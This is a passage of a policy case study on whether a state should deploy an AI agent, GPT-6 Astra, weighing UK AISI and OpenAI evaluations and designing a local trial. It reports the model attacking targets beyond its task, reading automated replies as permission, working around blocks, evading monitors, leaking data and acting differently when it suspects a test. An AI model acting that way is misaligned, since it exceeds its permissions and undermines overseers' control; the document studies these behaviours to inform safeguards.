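The evaluation showed that a version of Astra sometimes attacked targets nobody had asked it to attack, and did so more often than its predecessor in the same test.

Clearer instructions reduced the attacks from 12 percent of runs to 0.4 percent, and the ministries will write their agent's instructions. But 2 attacks in 500 runs are compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.4 percent, so the ministries cannot rely on instructions alone.

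Astra also often asked for permission before going out of bounds. The simulation automatically replied that Astra should use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A ministry that lets software answer such requests would recreate the problem, so an employee has to answer them.

It is harder to judge how far the result applies outside a simulation. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be fake, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it rightly believes that nobody can get hurt, the finding is weak evidence of how it would act against a real ministry. However, OpenAI notes that in earlier incidents, other developers' models wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before acting out of bounds. A model could therefore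 attack a real target that it believes is fake.

The product on offer also differs from the model that UK AISI tested. It has cyber classifiers, and OpenAI monitors the released model's tool use for signs of misbehaviour. The product therefore fails the sameness requirement, so the official cannot cite the evaluation in favour of buying the agent. She can still treat the evaluation as a warning about a closely related product and add restrictions because of it, since an unnecessary restriction does little harm and she can remove it later.

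She shouldn't assume that the safeguards solve the problem. OpenAI reports that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about misbehaviour than Sol's did, and that Astra can sometimes evade monitors when told to try. The product around the model can also have flaws. In 2025 the American institute found two in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which the institute at first thought nobody could exploit. It then combined them with a method for hijacking the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

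UK AISI's hacking tasks have little in common with writing to taxpayers. OpenAI's own workplace tests are closer, though the company made them deliberately difficult. With the default instruction to ask before important actions, Astra caused an unintended outcome in 3 percent of cases, compared with 8 percent for Sol. In tests for data leaks, Astra's rate was 4.5 percent with the instruction and 4.3 percent without it, so the instruction did not help. When a warning or an access refusal blocked it, Astra looked for a way around in 19 percent of low-stakes tests, compared with 64 percent for Sol.

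OpenAI concludes that Astra respects limits better than Sol, but UK AISI found the opposite in its simulation. Both findings can be right, because a model may behave well in an office and badly in a hacking contest. The official gives more weight to the failures OpenAI admits than to its favourable comparison, and a 4.5 percent rate of data leaks would worry any tax authority.

### What six people can find out in a month

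If each of the six can spare half of October, the state has about 60 working days. The times below are estimates.

| Work | Staff days | What the state learns |
|---|---|---|
| Write to UK AISI, and obtain a signed declaration from the supplier | 4 | Which version, tools and safeguards the product has, and how they differ from those tested |
| Have native speakers check 200 draft letters | 8 | Whether the agent writes the local language well enough |
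| Build copies of both ministries' systems with made-up records | 20 | Which files and functions the agent needs |
| Run 300 sessions on the copies and read the transcripts | 18 | Whether the released product, with its safeguards on, stays within its task |
| Check network connections and permissions | 8 | What the agent could reach if it misbehaved |

The staff can use two free tools from UK AISI. Transect helps people follow what an agent did, and optstop stops a test once the estimates are precise enough. The staff will still have to design the test themselves. Because UK AISI's agents misbehaved when they were stuck, half of the 300 sessions should contain an obstacle, such as a locked file that the agent seems to need.

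Suppose the agent stays within its task in all 150 ordinary sessions but works around the obstacle in 9 of the 150 sessions that have one, usually by opening a related file it was not supposed to read. The rate with obstacles is 6 percent, with an interval from 3 to 11 percent. The rate in ordinary sessions could still be as high as 2 percent. Native speakers reject 14 of the 200 letters, mostly for wrong legal terms.

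The agent may have noticed that the records were made up. Apollo Research, a private company that tested Astra for OpenAI over three days, found signs that the model knew it was being tested in 41 percent of samples at one setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not strong evidence either way. The official should be just as cautious about her own clean sessions.

### Refusal, limited use or full use

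Refusal is the simplest choice and needs no supervision. But it is less safe than it looks if the ministries then buy an agent built on GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol made fewer attacks in UK AISI's test but did worse in OpenAI's workplace tests, which are closer to the ministries' work. Refusal also wouldn't protect the state from other people's agents, one of which entered Australia's Medicare portal. If the ministries can manage well without any agent, refusal is reasonable, though the state would learn nothing about a technology that suppliers will keep offering.

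Full use would let the agent update tax and health records by itself. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with Astra, its monitor flagged 34 (0.063 percent) for behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to. That rate is low, but at the same rate two ministries running a thousand tasks between them each working day would have about three such cases a week. OpenAI warns that its internal tasks are not a direct measure of outside use, so the real number could be lower or higher. Six people could not investigate three incidents a week and also do their other work.

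The best choice is limited use. The agent prepares letters and suggests changes to records, and an employee checks each one before it takes effect. Most mistakes then take up some staff time, while the state finds out whether the agent is useful.

The obvious weakness is that an employee who approves two hundred changes a day will soon stop reading them. The technical staff can test this by planting ten wrong changes a week among the real ones. If employees miss more than two, the ministry reduces the number of changes each person handles. Approval also doesn't limit what the agent reads or leaks, so the state has to do that through permissions and network settings. These keep working when nobody is watching, so they protect a state with six technical staff better than approval does.

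### The decision record

The record fits on one page. The laws, like the trial, are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | The tax and health ministries may use the agent to draft letters and suggest changes to records. An employee approves each letter and change, and answers each request for permission. The agent works on a read-only copy, sees only the case in hand, and can connect only to the model's service. The health ministry uses it for appointments, not clinical notes. |
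| Legal basis | Procurement Act, section 14, which requires buyers to consider technical quality and does not forbid foreign evidence. Data Protection Act, section 9, which permits the supplier to process personal data under contract. |
| Report relied on | UK AISI's evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, 28 September 2026, as a reason for restrictions only. Supporting evidence: OpenAI's system card, edition of 29 September, and our trial of October 2026. |
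| Version | UK AISI tested a pre-release version without cyber classifiers. We are buying the released version named in the supplier's declaration, with all safeguards on. |
| Gaps | No institute has tested the released version in our language or on our systems. We do not know why UK AISI's two attack rates differ, and have asked. The model may behave differently when it suspects a test. |
| Reasons | UK AISI found that the model sometimes exceeds its task and may treat an automatic reply as permission. In our trial it worked around obstacles in 9 of 150 sessions. Approval, restricted files and a closed network limit the damage. We did not apply the 29.2 percent rate to office work, because the tasks differ. |
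| What would change our mind | We would consider fewer approvals if UK AISI found that the behaviour disappears with safeguards on. We would stop if the agent got past a restriction that was working properly. |
| Expiry | 28 March 2027, six months after UK AISI published its finding. |
| Responsible official | The chief information officer. |

She publishes the record without the network details. A supplier or a member of parliament can then see that the foreign evaluation justified the restrictions and that the permission to buy is based on the state's own trial.

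### If one fact changes

If the institute gets no access to the next version, as the 2026 access dispute showed can happen, the official keeps the ministries on their present version. The contract should require the supplier to keep offering that version for at least six months after a replacement appears.

If the supplier withdraws the old version anyway, she can allow the new one for the same limited tasks after another local trial, provided she records the missing evaluation as unknown and doesn't relax any condition. She also asks UK AISI whether it will test the model after release. If the local trial goes worse than the first one, the ministries stop using the agent.

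A private and a public evaluator have already reached different conclusions about Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found a meaningful risk to real systems but no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. In December, UK AISI reported that Astra had taken control of Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted route of attack. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports success in all 11 runs that finished. That result is compatible with a true success rate as low as 76 percent.

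The official should compare the test conditions before she decides whom to believe. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), Zero Energy had no human defenders, UK AISI had turned off one of the protections in Windows, and the models had no safeguards. A router error also let the models reach internal systems sooner than UK AISI had intended. Irregular may have meant something stricter by "fully hardened", in which case both findings could be correct.

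The router error makes the result weaker evidence about outside attackers but more relevant to the ministries, because an agent they install also starts inside the network, and with a login, which the models in the test did not have. The official therefore moves the agent to a separate part of the network and orders a new security assessment. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the centre also advises organisations to fix flaws within hours and make sure they can isolate a compromised system while essential services continue.

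If two institutes had run the same test on the same version and still disagreed, she would ask both for their logs and keep the restriction warranted by the worse finding. She would also set a date, perhaps a month away, to decide with whatever explanation she had by then. Averaging the results would be a mistake, because one may come from a faulty test.

*The developer updates the model.* OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about two weeks after the state's decision. UK AISI tested that model too, and it completed Zero Energy in all 12 runs. But according to TRT Haber, OpenAI replied that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the released one has stricter safeguards. The official now has a report on the new model but still has none on the released product.

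According to WHO, Singapore's medicines regulator approves a change to a registered medicine faster if one of its five reference agencies has already approved the identical change and the company can prove it. No AI institute approves updates, so the official has to treat the new version as a new product. The supplier needs her written consent before switching the ministries to it.

Two people can repeat the 150 sessions with obstacles in about a week. The repeat would reveal a large deterioration but could easily miss a doubling from 6 to 12 percent, which takes about 360 sessions with each version to detect reliably. A similar result would therefore justify keeping the present restrictions but not loosening them.

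Published findings can change even if the model does not. OpenAI revised the Astra system card on three dates in September, and one revision corrected Astra's scores on a test of health questions after a set-up error. The decision record therefore gives the edition she used.

*An incident occurs at home.* Suppose the agent opens 400 patients' files that have nothing to do with its task. The technical staff cut off its account and save the logs, ideally within an hour, which is about how long UK AISI took to contain its own incident after discovering it. The tax ministry pauses its copy of the agent too, until someone knows whether the fault is in the shared software. The official informs the supplier, OpenAI and UK AISI, and has the lawyer check whether the state must tell the patients.

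She then re-examines the decision within ten working days. If the state mistakenly gave the agent too much access, she can correct the permissions and restart it. If the agent got past a restriction that was working properly, she ends its use, because the case for limited use depended on those restrictions. She should announce the incident before she knows the cause. UK AISI did much the same. It followed its incident report with a security update on 1 October and an analysis of the models' behaviour on 23 October.

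The official would respond differently to an attack from outside. In late November an AI-powered attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions left many online benefit services unavailable for days. After a similar attack at home, the official would check the state's defences first and reopen this decision only if the agent had played a part. Both ministries also need to be able to work without the agent at short notice.

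### Reviewing the state's reliance

WHO advises authorities to choose measures of reliance and decide when to assess them. Its examples are costs saved, the number of products that reach the market and how quickly, and staff time moved to higher-risk areas. These mostly measure efficiency, and a state could do well on all of them by accepting every foreign report unread, so the official adds measures of how good the decisions are.

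| Measure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Staff time saved | Days spent on each decision, compared with an estimate for running the foreign tests at home |
| Time moved to local work | Days spent on language checks, trials and network security |
| Speed | Days from the foreign report to the decision |
| Findings that held up | Foreign findings that the institute later corrected or that a local trial contradicted |
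| Conditions that worked | Planted errors that employees caught, and restrictions still in place at an unannounced check |
| Independent judgement | Whether a colleague who sees the same evidence, but not the decision, reaches the same result |

The last measure takes a colleague about two days. If the colleague disagrees with the decision, the written reasons were not enough to lead to it. Agreement does not prove the decision was right, since both people may have made the same mistake.

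The first review is in March 2027, when the decision expires, and later reviews are yearly. Between reviews, one person spends an hour a week checking UK AISI's blog, the system card's list of changes and the OECD's incident monitor. The monitor can give early warning. For example, OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026) listed the model's launch before anyone had reported harm from it. The entry's summary is AI-generated, so it is a reason to look for the original report, not evidence.

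Over time, officials may stop thinking about the foreign reports and simply file them. The official looks for these signs:

- In a year, nobody recorded a departure from a foreign finding or sent an institute a question.
- Several decision records list the same gaps in the same words.
- The state made decisions within a day or two of receiving the report.
- Officials renewed expired decisions without new evidence.
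- Nobody can name a result that would have changed the last decision.

A year without departures is weak evidence by itself. If a careful state departs from a foreign finding in one out of five decisions, it will still have no departures in four decisions about 41 percent of the time. A year without questions is more worrying, because almost every report leaves out something a buyer needs to know. Staff who know that someone counts their questions may send pointless ones, so the reviewer should read the questions and check whether any answer affected a decision.

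If the signs appear, the official can have a colleague draft the next decision from the local evidence alone, before either of them opens the foreign report. They then compare the draft with the report and write down what the report changed. If the report changes nothing several times in a row, the state may be paying too little attention to foreign evaluations. If the draft is always empty until they open the report, the state is no longer doing its own part of the work.
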